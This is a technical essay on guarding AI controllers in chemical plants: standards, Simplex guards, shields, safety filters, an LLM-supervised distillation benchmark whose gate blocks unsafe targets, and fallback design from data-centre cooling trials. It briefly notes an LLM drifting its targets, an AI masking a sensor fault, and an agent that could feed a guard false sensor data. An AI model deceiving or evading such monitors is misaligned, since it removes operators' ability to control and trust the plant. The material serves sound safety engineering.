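Published standards give little support for moving AI inside the safety instrumented system (SIS). IEC 61511 mentions AI only where it allows a site to choose a programmable logic solver based on its record in earlier use. For a SIL 2 function, a formal assessment must show, among other things, that the device doesn't use AI. This clause doesn't cover logic solvers that qualify under the general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, so it doesn't ban AI throughout the SIS.

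TR 5469 sorts the possibilities more systematically. One scale describes where the AI is:

- Level A is AI inside the safety-related system. A1 allows it to make automated decisions and A2 doesn't, as with AI that only diagnoses faults.
- Level B is AI that engineers use only while developing the safety-related system.
- Level C is AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly.
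- Level D is AI outside the safety function that has no effect on it, because of sufficient segregation and control of the AI's behaviour.

The other scale describes how well engineers can vouch for the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, and additional methods can fill the gaps for Class II. According to the report, no known methods would reduce the risk sufficiently for Class III, and deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III than Class I.

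An AI controller on a column needs more than a fully separate SIS to qualify as Level D. Vendors would like that classification because Level D is the only level at which the report's table allows Class III technology or lets the AI keep learning in service. But the report's example of Level C is an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system, and the AI that moved the column to 4.5 bar raised that rate. To claim Level D, the vendor would also have to show that something outside the AI, such as a pressure clamp in the DCS, keeps it from running closer to the trip. The table is only an example in a report that sets no requirements, but the reasoning is sound.

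Level C also covers AI that provides extra protection and whose failure isn't critical. An AI might detect the early signs of a pressure rise and shut off the steam at 4.6 bar, while the fixed trip at 5 bar stays in place. If engineers wire the AI's output so that it can close the shutoff valve but not hold it open, a faulty AI can cause needless shutdowns but can't block the trip. This is probably the most defensible way to connect AI to a SIS today. Needless shutdowns are still undesirable, because each is followed by a restart, when the column is far from its normal conditions.

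The report describes a non-AI supervisory function that confines an AI controller's output to a safe range. It warns that simple limits can be so tight that the AI behaves like the limiter, which would make the AI pointless. Its other suggestions include a simpler, non-AI backup controller and several AI models that vote.

A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. Its three parts will cover requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, the first part covers AI within a safety function, the use of AI to develop a safety function, and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Nearly every process plant with an AI controller uses the last arrangement.

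None of the specification's three parts was finished by mid-2026. In May, *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026) listed all three as in progress, along with a third edition of IEC 61508. Comments on a draft of the examples had closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. At the end of June, the consultancy Reynolds & Moore was still teaching the specification from a draft, with a warning that its content might change. A contract signed now can't sensibly require compliance with the specification, but it could require the vendor to review the design once the text is final.

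Belliardi, secretary of the IEC committee for industrial automation, also points out that probabilistic behaviour makes risk hard to quantify and that incidents with AI may not be reproducible. Both are problems for a method that relies on failure rates and tests. A valve's failure rate, *λ*, comes from data on thousands of similar valves, but there is no such population for a model trained for one column.

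Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote about the same work from a manufacturer's side in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. He expects that if he had to defend using AI in a safety function today, people would ask why he had taken the risk. He can also imagine being asked, after a future accident that AI would have prevented, why he hadn't used it.

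## Software that checks each AI command before it reaches the plant

A trip or a relief valve acts only when the process is already close to harm, and either one interrupts production. Most bad commands need a milder response. If an AI commands 95% steam for a column that needs 62%, the steam valve should receive a more sensible value and the column should keep running. A program between the AI and the control loops, here called the guard, can do this. It checks every command during normal running, then passes, corrects or refuses it.

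The guard is software, so it can crash, run late, read a false measurement or contain a wrong equation. The safety instrumented system (SIS) therefore has to stay in place. A good guard should keep the AI well away from the trip points so that the SIS rarely has to act.

### Clamps and rate limits

The simplest guard combines a clamp, which cuts a command back to an allowed range, with a rate limit, which caps the change per step:

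$$u_k = u_{k-1} + \min\bigl(\Delta,\ \max(-\Delta,\ c_k - u_{k-1})\bigr)$$

Here *c_k* is the AI's command after the clamp, *u_k* is the value the guard sends to the valve, and *Δ* is the largest allowed change. Suppose the clamp allows 30% to 70%, *Δ* is one percentage point a minute, and the valve is at 62%. If the AI commands 95%, the clamp cuts this to 70%. The rate limit then sends 63% in the first minute and reaches 70% in the eighth, which gives an operator some time to notice.

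The rate limit delays good commands as much as bad ones. If the column's pressure is rising and the AI commands a cut in steam from 62% to 40%, the limit stretches the cut over 22 minutes. Engineers can avoid this by setting a slow limit for opening the steam valve and a fast one for closing it.

Clamps and rate limits don't take the state of the plant into account. Steam at 70% is harmless on a column with good cooling but dangerous on one that has just lost its cooling water. A clamp tight enough for the second case would restrict the AI unnecessarily during normal operation.

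### The recoverable set

A hypothetical tank illustrates what a better check has to calculate. An AI controls the inlet valve, and the SIS trips when the level reaches 90%. The guard checks the tank every 10 seconds. When it commands the valve to close, the fill rate *r*, in percent of the tank per second, falls linearly to zero over 20 seconds.

During those 20 seconds the average fill rate is *r*/2, so the level rises by another 10*r*. The level may also pass one check and then rise by 10*r* before the next. The guard therefore has to act by

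$$L_{act} = 90 - 10r - 10r$$

The limit is 80% when the tank fills at 0.5% per second and 88% when it fills at 0.1% per second. A fixed limit of 88% would be too high during fast filling, because a level of 87.9% would pass the check and reach the trip about four seconds later. A fixed limit of 80% is safe at both rates but leaves 8% of the tank unused during slow filling.

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the plant within its limits. The tank's fallback just closes the valve, so a state is recoverable if *L* + 10*r* is at most 90. When the level rises at 0.5% per second, the set extends up to 85%. The guard acts at 80% because above that level the tank would be outside the set by the next check.

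Such a simple formula is seldom available for real equipment. Yang, Islam and colleagues identify the region with barrier certificates, a kind of mathematical proof. Roughly, engineers look for a function of the plant's state that is negative throughout a region. They then prove that the function can't rise past zero while the fallback is in control, which means the plant can't leave that region.

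The set depends on the fallback, not on the AI. At the faster fill rate, a valve that closes in 10 seconds would let the guard wait until the level reaches 82.5%. If the valve wears and takes 40 seconds, the level can rise from 80% to 95%, and the SIS trips. The guard's code would still assume the old closing time, so whoever maintains the valve should also check that assumption.

### Simplex

The standard design built on this idea is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has three parts: a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple one that people trust, and switching logic that chooses between them.

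Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. A fast program, too complex to verify, sorts a list. A small verified routine lets it rearrange items but not add or delete any, and then checks that the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow verified program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

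A steam command has no single correct value to check against, so Sha's method checks the state it would lead to. The logic rejects a command if that state might be outside the region that the simple controller can stabilise, and otherwise accepts it. On the distillation column, the AI would be the complex controller and a PID controller the simple one. The DCS would run the switching logic, with a bumpless transfer between the two.

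Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight control software has a backup based on control laws from the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft in states from which the backup could take over. This rule is hard to meet for a column like the one at Yokkaichi, which may have no proven simple controller to define this recoverable set. If the fallback is an operator setting the valves by hand, the set is smaller, and it shrinks further when that operator is busy elsewhere.

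Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, proposed Simplex for manufacturers that were afraid to upgrade their control software. They put a trusted safety unit between the new software and everything outside it, including the devices themselves if necessary. An AI would then be able to reach a valve only through the safety unit. In one demonstration, they let audience members insert bugs into software balancing a pendulum, and reported that the bugs could not make the control worse than before.

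The three-computer version also tolerates the failure of one computer, but it can respond more slowly. The computers vote to remove a misbehaving leader, which can take up to twice the longest sampling period. With the tank's 10-second checks, the delay could reach 20 seconds, so the guard would have to act at 75% instead of 80% when the tank fills fast.

According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the guard or the fallback, that both run on time, and that the fallback works despite every fault the designers have assumed. A guard on the AI's own server fails the first requirement, since whatever crashes the AI may also crash the guard.

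*A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (Shou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a research design for process control by Cui and colleagues. The design accepts a learned controller's action only if the action meets set conditions for safety and stability. Otherwise, a model predictive controller or a stabilising fallback supplies the action.

### Shields and safety filters

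Switching to the fallback is a large response to one bad command. A shield instead corrects the command and leaves the AI in control. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) distinguishes three shielding methods. Masking lets the AI choose only from safe actions, replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, and projection picks the safe action closest to the AI's choice.

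Suppose the tank is 85% full and filling at 0.1% per second, and the AI asks for 0.5% per second. A replacement shield might close the valve. Projection would allow 0.25% per second, the fastest rate that keeps the level from exceeding 90% over the next 20 seconds.

A predictive safety filter does the projection with a model of the plant. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual form, which resembles MPC:

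$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|\hat u - u_0\|^2$$

subject to

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k, \qquad x_{k+1} \in X, \qquad u_k \in U, \qquad x_N \in X_f$$

Here *û* is the AI's command and *u₀* is the one the filter sends. The matrices *A* and *B* predict the plant's next state from its present state *x_k* and the command. *X* and *U* are the allowed states and commands. The last condition requires the predicted states to end in a terminal set *X_f*, from which the plant can stay safe indefinitely. Like MPC, the filter plans a series of commands and sends only the first, but it chooses the safe command nearest to the AI's rather than the best one.

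Sometimes no safe command exists. If the tank is at 89% and filling at 0.5% per second, even closing the valve leads to a trip. *FAITH* (2026) points out that a smallest-change filter doesn't define which action would do the least harm in this situation. Programmers have to decide this in advance, and for the tank, the least harmful action is still to close the valve.

Yin and colleagues tested filters only in simulation. In one test, a controller with added noise ran four connected tanks. Without a filter, it broke the limits in 41% of time steps at one noise level and 49% at a higher one. The model-based filter eliminated these violations at both noise levels, and so did the team's own filter, which learns its constraints by trial and error.

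Their results for a pole balanced on a cart are less reassuring. In a tracking task with moderately strong noise, the controller broke the limits in 23% of steps without a filter and in 68% with the model-based one. At the highest noise level, the filter's solver found no solution. The filter used a simplified linear model of a nonlinear system, which may explain part of this, and the comparison comes from people promoting a rival filter. Still, it shows that a controller can break limits more often with a filter that relies on a poor model than with no filter.

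Their learned filter stayed within the limits in all these tests and, for the tanks, needed less than a hundredth of the calculation. That saving matters little for a process that needs a check every 10 seconds. They also derived a mathematical certificate for the filter. The certificate assumes linear behaviour and contains *A* and *B*, so engineers need a model of the plant to prove the filter safe, although they can train it without one.

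Evidence from real equipment is harder to find. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) combines a predictive filter with a learned speed controller that ran on an actual loader, but a chemical reaction can't be paused the way a loader can.

### What the guarantees assume

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, compare what several of these methods require. A plant engineer would want to know three things about each:

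| Check | Model of the plant | Disturbances | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp or rate limit | None | No promise about their effects | None |
| Simplex | A correct recoverable set for the fallback | No worse than those assumed in calculating the set | Must show the true state |
| Shield | Must include every state an action could lead to | Must be in the model | Must show the true state |
| Predictive filter | Must hold over the whole prediction | None in the basic form; other versions reserve a margin | Must show the true state |

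If the tank's level sensor reads 3 points low, the guard doesn't act until the true level is 83% when the tank fills fast, and the level can reach 93%. If liquid also enters through a second pipe that the guard can't close, and nothing drains the tank, the level keeps rising and no state is recoverable.

Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that the controller can observe the plant's state. This assumption is the hardest to meet in an exothermic reactor, because no ordinary sensor measures how much unreacted feed has accumulated. A guard has to estimate that amount from the heat released so far. It should also read the sensors directly, since an agent that can substitute a calculated temperature for a measured one could otherwise give the guard false data.

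Some designs try to allow for errors in the plant model. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that can trigger the switch when uncertainty about the plant grows, even if the plant is still inside its usual limits. This covers some physical failures as well as software ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a method that learns the model from data and estimates how uncertain it is. The method's guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and it holds only if those estimates are right.

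### A language model in charge of a simulated column

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports the most informative test on a chemical process. In a simulated distillation column, a large language model set purity targets for both products every five minutes, and a model predictive controller carried them out. A first program checked that the targets were physically sensible. A gate then copied the state of the simulated column and ran the copy 30 minutes ahead under the proposed targets. If the copy broke any of nine limits on purities, liquid levels, flows and actuators, the gate blocked the proposal and used the last accepted target instead. It also logged the limit that caused the block and the margin to all nine. After the gate, a rate limiter smoothed the targets.

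The gate contained one failure very well. After a 20% rise in feed, the language model sometimes treated the disturbed purity as its new target and followed it down. This happened in 6 of 10 runs under the worst conditions. The gate cut the worst error, measured as total deviation from the specification over an hour, from 11.46 to 0.774.

But the gate didn't bring the column back. It passed each early step down because 30 minutes at that target broke no limit, and the danger came from the steps that would follow. By the time the gate blocked a proposal, the last accepted target had already drifted. Giving the language model one more instruction worked better. This eliminated the failure in all 10 runs and reduced the typical error to 0.126 without the gate, compared with 0.486 with the gate and the old instructions.

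One remedy for an AI that carries out procedures is to check the whole plan before the AI takes the first step. *From Detection to Action* (2026) tests fault-recovery plans this way, against interlocks, operating limits and the process dynamics. The tests can't cover steps the AI has not yet planned.

In Rosenthal's larger trial, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. It blocked 534 of them because the specified purity of the top product, 0.99, was also its upper safety limit, and the column tended to settle slightly above it, by at most 0.0006, which is not dangerous. In one set of operating conditions, the gate rejected the specified purity at the first step. It had no accepted target to fall back on yet, so all 50 runs ended there. Rosenthal's first recommendation is to set targets slightly inside the limits. A target of 0.989 would probably have prevented most of these blocks.

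In 318 of the blocks, the gate still replaced a harmful proposal with the correct specification. Many of these corrections were partly luck, because the gate had reacted to the badly placed purity limit rather than to the AI's mistake.

The test conditions were ideal for the gate because its forecasts came from an exact copy of the simulated column, whereas a real plant always differs from its model. Rosenthal also acknowledges that the gate's perfect detection rate follows from how detection is defined, because the same forecast determines both whether a proposal is blocked and whether it counts as unsafe.

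In the test without the gate, the language model had about a third of the MPC controller's error when moving the column to its targets from unusual conditions, but about ten times the MPC controller's error when rejecting disturbances. A site could therefore reasonably leave disturbances to MPC and let the AI propose targets only when conditions change.

### Checking the controller before it starts

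Testing can also screen out a poor controller before it sends any commands. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tests a trained controller in simulated scenarios, concentrating on those near the boundary between success and failure. It then approves the controller, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, a PID or MPC fallback runs the plant.

The tests used a simulated paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. A controller counted as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of operating scenarios. Of the controllers the method approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method produced a definite decision for 88.6% of the controllers it examined.

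The mathematical guarantee is looser, allowing up to a 10% chance of approving an unsafe controller. It also holds only if the new controller comes from the same population as the 500 used for calibration. Most engineers would naturally break that condition by training, say, fifty controllers and submitting the one with the highest score. The method can screen out bad candidates, but an approved controller still needs software that checks its commands.

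### NAMUR's Verification of Request

Process companies have their own version of the guard in the recommendations for plant control systems published by NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries. Pakala and Diedrich (2025) explain in *Modelling of the NAMUR NE 178 "Verification of Request" concept* that recommendation NE 175 gives outside applications read-only access to plant data, and NE 178 adds a way for them to write back. An outside optimiser sends a request, and the core control system determines how to handle it.

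Valve World Expo lists the steps that NE 178 prescribes. If an optimiser in the cloud asked for 152 °C on the distillation column, they might work like this:

1. **Authentication and authorisation.** The system confirms who sent the request and that this sender may ask for a column temperature.
2. **Verification.** It tests whether 152 °C is acceptable in the column's present state.
3. **Mapping.** It translates the request into a setpoint for a particular loop, whose name the optimiser doesn't need to know.
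4. **Acceptance.** An operator or a plant rule agrees to the change.
5. **Mapping verification.** The system checks that the translated command still matches the request, for example that it hasn't gone to the neighbouring column.

The sender then receives the status of the request without seeing the internal workings of the plant's control system. This feedback also helps with control, because an AI that assumes the column received 152 °C when the system refused the request will misread the temperatures that follow.

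The sequence is a framework for checks, not a safety calculation, so the protection depends heavily on whether a site puts a simple clamp or a forecast like Rosenthal's in the verification step. Pakala and Diedrich demonstrated the concept on a single water tank, which provides little evidence of how it would work in a large plant where many requests compete for the same equipment. Google's two-layer check on its data-centre AI, described in a later section, follows a similar pattern.

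NE 178 suits an AI outside the core control system, such as Honeywell's agents, which run on separate computers. An AI block inside the DCS, as Yokogawa plans, sends its output directly to neighbouring blocks rather than through a gateway. The block that checks its commands therefore has to sit on the same connection, preferably running on a different processor.

### What a guard costs

Every guard reduces performance somewhat. The tank loses up to a tenth of its capacity during fast filling, and a cautious engineer would subtract more for sensor errors and a slow valve. With Simplex, the loss depends on how closely engineers can calculate the recoverable set. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026) reduce the loss for mobile robots by choosing among several fallback controllers and recalculating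 the safe region as conditions change. The plant equivalent might be one PID tuning for winter and another for summer.

In theory, the loss need not be permanent. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that an AI can reach the best possible long-run performance behind a filter if the filter is permissive enough. A vendor should therefore train the AI with the filter switched on, because an AI trained without it will keep sending commands that never reach the plant.

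Frequent switching, or chattering, is a more immediate nuisance. If the AI regains control of the tank's valve as soon as the level drops below 80%, it soon loses it again, as with the automatic returns described earlier. This wears out the valve and sends an uneven flow to the units downstream. Jin and colleagues warn of such oscillations when a shield intervenes only at the last moment. Their shield looks several steps ahead and picks the safe action with the best prospects, but they tested it only on simulated grids. It would help to return control to the AI only below 70%, or to require a person's approval, as for any other reversion.

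A smallest-change filter avoids the abrupt switch, but it can let the level creep up until it sits just below the trip. This happens if the AI keeps commanding more liquid, because the filter allows as much as it safely can each time. Any small disturbance then trips the SIS, much as it did when the AI ran the column at 4.5 bar. The filter should have its own lower limit, such as 85%, to leave a five-point margin for disturbances.

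Operators may also be unable to tell whose command is acting. In three of Rosenthal's five scenarios at normal operating conditions, the gate blocked 11 of 12 proposals in every run. After the first step, the language model had no influence, and the gate held the column at the specification. A screen that showed "AI in control" would have been wrong for 55 minutes of the hour. An operator might also have credited the AI with the good results and trusted it more afterward.

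The display should therefore show the AI's request next to the value that the valve or loop received, and the limit that caused any difference. An alarm should sound if the guard intervenes in more than, say, a tenth of commands over an hour. At that rate, either the AI is unsuited to the present conditions or a limit is wrong, and an engineer should investigate while the fallback runs the plant.

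## Running the plant without the AI

After a reversion, the fallback may have to run the plant for ten minutes while somebody restarts a server, or for three weeks while engineers retrain a model. A PID controller that takes over without a jump can still run a distillation column poorly over three weeks. A plant therefore needs more than one fallback and a way to confirm beforehand that each one works.

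### Five modes, from the AI down to shutdown

A fallback is graceful if the plant loses capability in steps and each mode can take over from the state the previous mode left the plant in. A distillation column with a full set of controls has five modes. The durations are rough figures for a column of ordinary size.

| Mode | What the column has lost | Typical trigger | Who must be present | How long it can last |
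|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Nothing | Normal running | The usual control room operator | Indefinitely |
| MPC | Part of the AI's savings | The AI's output stops, or the guard corrects too many commands | The usual operator, with a control engineer on call | Months |
| PID with fixed setpoints | Coordination between loops, so the column must stay further from its limits | The MPC server fails, or its predictions stop matching the column | An operator with time to review the setpoints every hour or so | Days or weeks |
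| Manual | Automatic correction | A loop's sensor fails, or the loop starts to swing | An operator who watches little else, and a colleague outside who can read gauges and check valves | Hours |
| Orderly shutdown | Production | Too many loops in manual, or too few people | Control room and field operators, and a shift supervisor | Until restart |

Unlike a trip or an emergency shutdown, an orderly shutdown takes hours, and people carry it out in sequence before any protective device has to act. On a distillation column, they can pause halfway by stopping the feed and product flows and returning all the condensed liquid to the top, which keeps the column hot and ready to restart.

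Further down the table, the plant depends less on equipment and more on people, so manual operation is not automatically safe. If one operator can look after at most three loops in manual, the site should decide in advance to start the shutdown if a fourth fails, because nobody will want to make that decision at the time.

The next mode depends on what failed, and it may not be the next one down. If the AI and the MPC share a server and the server crashes, the column goes straight to PID. If the temperature sensor is faulty, switching from the AI to MPC and then to PID does not help, since all three use the same reading. The temperature loop has to go to manual, or to a controller that uses a different measurement, while the other loops stay in automatic.

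Many plants lack some of these modes. At Yokkaichi, when the AI is off, operators run the column mostly by hand. A company that installs an AI on such a column needs enough operators to run it that way, or must first build an intermediate control mode.

### Google's data centres in 2018

The first well-documented industrial AI controller with a designed fallback ran cooling equipment in data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it grew out of a system that only made recommendations, which Google had used since 2016. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort, and asked whether the AI could implement them itself.

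Every five minutes, the new system took a snapshot from thousands of sensors and sent it to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperatures. From the combinations that met its safety constraints, the system picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use and sent it back to the data centre.

Gamble and Gao listed eight safeguards, two of which screened each action before it took effect. The AI estimated its own uncertainty and discarded low-confidence actions, and a two-layer check tested the rest. The first layer compared each action with constraints the operators had defined. The second ran in the data centre's local control system with its own constraints, so a fault in the cloud could not remove them.

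Two more safeguards worked while the AI was in control: constant communication between the cloud and the site, and continuous monitoring for violated constraints. The remaining four were for removing the AI from control. A violation triggered an automatic failover to a "neutral state", with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. On-site rules served as the backup. A human could override the AI at any time.

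This is still a good specification of the parts, but it leaves out most of what an engineer would need to copy the system. Gamble and Gao did not define the neutral state, say how long a failover took, or report how often one happened.

Google reported that it deliberately kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the AI could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Even so, cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. With a 30% saving, returning to the baseline raises the energy used for each unit of cooling by about 43%. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Each widening would have put the cooling system into states from which the on-site rules had never had to take over.

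### The DeepMind and Trane trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar controller in much more detail. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane, a maker of building equipment, at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI controlled the chiller plant, which cools water for the air conditioning. Every five minutes it chose twelve values, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run.

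The existing controls were a rule-based program called the sequence of operations, and they had control by default. The AI could send recommendations at any time, but the plant accepted them only after an operator flipped a switch on the building's own system. Control then went back to the old rules for any of these reasons:

- The AI had violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount.
- The AI had produced no action at all, because of a bug or because its constraints contradicted each other.
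- DeepMind's team or the building system's provider was uncomfortable with the recommendations and disabled the AI by hand. Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could return.

The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measured values, some of which depended on numbers that the facility managers had chosen. The managers had never had to write down their constraints so rigorously. In some cycles the limits contradicted each other and ruled out every possible action, and the team had to work with Trane to find and fix the conflicts. Adding limits to an AI can therefore cause more reversions, for reasons unrelated to danger.

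Bad data also ended AI control. Sensors stuck at one value, jumped, or gave physically impossible readings. The software detected many of these faults and filled short gaps with earlier readings. But the team found some faults only by watching the AI closely or by noticing that the plant had removed it from control. So an unexplained reversion is worth investigating, even if the fallback works well.

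Luo and colleagues don't report how many of these handovers occurred, so the paper doesn't show how often the plant needed to fall back on the old rules. But the old rules did run regularly, because the researchers alternated the two controllers daily for about three months at each site to compare them fairly. The AI used roughly 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and it met most constraints about as often.

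The daily alternation between the AI and the old rules makes this the best-tested fallback in the public record, although testing it was not the purpose. The fallback was better tuned than usual because engineers had adjusted the old rules while preparing the buildings for the AI, and it never had to take over after a year of neglect.

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) counts the trials as a documented case of guardrails and fallback, but describes them as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Rawat doesn't count Google's earlier controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been predictive control, although Luo and colleagues call their core algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres. Whether Google's controller used reinforcement learning or predictive control makes little difference to the fallback.

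### What changes in a hazardous process

Neither system is still in use, and neither controlled a process that could explode. If a chiller plant performs badly for an hour, people are uncomfortable or servers run hot, and a data centre can shut down some servers to reduce the heat. Luo and colleagues could permit small violations of the limits on measured values. Their AI used 5% of its decisions, about 14 a day, to try actions whose predicted effects were uncertain. Nobody should allow such trials on an exothermic reactor, where unreacted feed can accumulate.

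A building's old controls could run it without extra staff, as they had before the AI was installed. But a chemical company often buys an AI for the unit that its old controls handled worst.

More recent work on cooling has focused on keeping the AI within its limits. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a method that corrects the AI's actions after it chooses them. The method led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties in the training score did. Such corrections should make reversions rarer, but they don't improve the controller that takes over.

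In 2024, a commercial data centre in China introduced a learned controller on 4 of the 11 cooling units in one server room, then on 6, and finally on all of them. Units not yet switched over stayed on PID control. A refinery with several parallel furnaces or columns could introduce AI in the same way, but always leave one of them on conventional control.

The later installations, at Yokkaichi and Fadhili, are in hazardous plants. Yokogawa reported that the early results at Fadhili held despite changes in ambient conditions. If the AI agents are switched off, the conventional controls will have to handle the same changes, including afternoon heat, but Yokogawa has not published how well they would do so.

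### The guidance of December 2025

The most direct official statement on fallbacks is the guidance mentioned earlier from CISA, ASD's ACSC (the Australian cyber security centre) and seven other agencies. The NSA, one of the nine, announced it on 3 December (NSA, 2025). It is voluntary and covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

The agencies want a failsafe that returns each process to conventional or manual control, and they want an AI to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Companies should add the new ways an AI can fail to their existing safety and incident procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. "Bypass" here means working without the AI, not disabling a trip, so a site that copies the wording into its procedures should change it. Companies should also list every AI component and everything that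 relies on one. The list helps during a reversion, because a report or an alarm that depends on the AI's output no longer makes sense when the AI stops.

The agencies also advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They don't say what the limit should be. A person who had to approve a new steam setpoint every minute would face 480 requests in an eight-hour shift, and would soon approve them without looking. A more workable reading is that the AI may act alone within a tested range, but a person has to approve anything that widens the range, changes the control logic or starts an irreversible step. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

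The guidance gives no numbers for the thresholds at which a plant should default to non-AI systems, and a sensible number depends on how well the fallback performs. In the Trane trials, some limits were so tight that both the AI and the old rules violated them, so a threshold based on those limits would have removed the AI and left the plant no better off. Suppose the distillation column spends 3% of its time more than a degree from its target under PID control. A threshold of 6% over a shift would remove an AI that is clearly worse than PID, but a threshold of 2% could remove one that is better.

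The agencies ask companies to test the AI thoroughly, first away from the plant and then on more realistic equipment, and to maintain people's manual skills. They don't ask companies to test the conventional controls that would take over from the AI, and those controls can fail in several ways.

### Old tuning and new operating points

Engineers tune a PID controller to the equipment's condition at the time, but that condition changes. Luo and colleagues saw dirt and scale reduce the chillers' performance over months and years, and saw it jump back up after cleaning. They retrained the AI every day so it could follow such changes. A PID controller with fixed tuning can't follow them, and while the AI is in control, nobody sees that the tuning no longer fits the equipment.

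A small calculation shows how bad it can get. Treat the column as a dead time *θ*, during which a valve movement has no visible effect, followed by a gradual response whose time constant equals the controller's integral time *Tᵢ*. A PI loop on such a column is stable only if

$$\frac{K_c\,K_p\,\theta}{T_i} < \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57$$

where *K_c* is the controller's gain and *K_p* is how far the temperature eventually moves for each percentage point of valve opening. Take the tuning used earlier, with *K_c* at 1.5% per °C and *Tᵢ* at 10 minutes. If *K_p* is 0.8 °C and the dead time is 5 minutes, the left side is 0.6 and the loop settles well.

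Two years later, mechanics have fitted a steam valve that passes twice as much steam per point of opening, and a lower feed rate has increased the dead time to 7 minutes. The left side is now 1.5 × 1.6 × 7 / 10, or 1.68. The PI controller takes over smoothly, but the temperature then starts to swing, and the swings grow until the valve reaches the ends of its range.

An engineer can check for this without a full trial. With the loop in manual, the engineer moves the valve by two points, watches the temperature for about an hour, and recalculates. Sites should repeat the check after any change to the valve, the sensor or the usual feed rate.

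Good tuning is not enough if the AI has moved the plant to an operating point the old controls can't hold. Suppose running the column hotter recovers more product, but the product fails its specification above 152 °C. The AI holds the temperature with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, so it can target 151.4 °C and exceed 152 °C only about 2% of the time. PID control has a standard deviation of 1 °C, so at the same target it exceeds the limit about 27% of the time. It needs a target of 150 °C to match the AI's 2%, so the reversion has to lower the target as well as change the controller.

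The rest of the site may also have adapted to the AI. If the AI at Yokkaichi saves about 40% of the steam, as ENEOS Materials says, returning to manual operation would take about 67% more steam than the column uses now. A company that had given the spare steam to another unit, or retired a boiler, could no longer return to manual operation, even if every controller worked.

To test the fallback, engineers can search the plant's records for the most extreme conditions in which the AI has run over the past few months, and start the fallback from each of them in a simulator. Conditions from which the fallback fails are outside the plant's recoverable set, and the engineers then have to improve the fallback or keep the AI away from those conditions. They should also add up the steam, cooling water and power that the whole site would need with every AI off at once.

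Some fallback controllers can be tested in the background while the AI runs the plant. *LC-Opt (2025)*, a benchmark for data-centre cooling, proposes a "shadow mode" for a new AI, in which operators log its decisions and compare them with those of the existing controls. An MPC or rule-based fallback can be compared with the AI in the same way. This doesn't work for a PID controller that is tracking the valve for a bumpless transfer, because its output would match the AI's however badly it was tuned. Shadow mode also can't test how any controller handles the results of its own actions, since those actions aren't applied to the plant.

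### A faulty sensor that both controllers use

At one of the Trane sites, the AI learned to work around a sensor error. The limit on the chilled water was 45 °F, measured by a master sensor in the shared pipe. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the master, so a chiller set to 45 °F delivered water at 43 °F by the master's reading. The AI set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the master's reading to exactly 45 °F and saved energy.

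A fallback that sets the chiller to 45 °F in this situation wastes a little energy but does no harm. If the chiller's sensor had instead read 2 °F low, the AI would have learned to set the chiller to 43 °F, which would have hidden the fault. Reverting to the old setpoint of 45 °F would then have exposed the fault by producing water at 47 °F, over the limit, even though the old controls had worked for years.

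If the master sensor is wrong, neither controller can help. Reverting may even do harm by reassuring the operators, because they have removed the suspect AI and the false reading shows the process on target.

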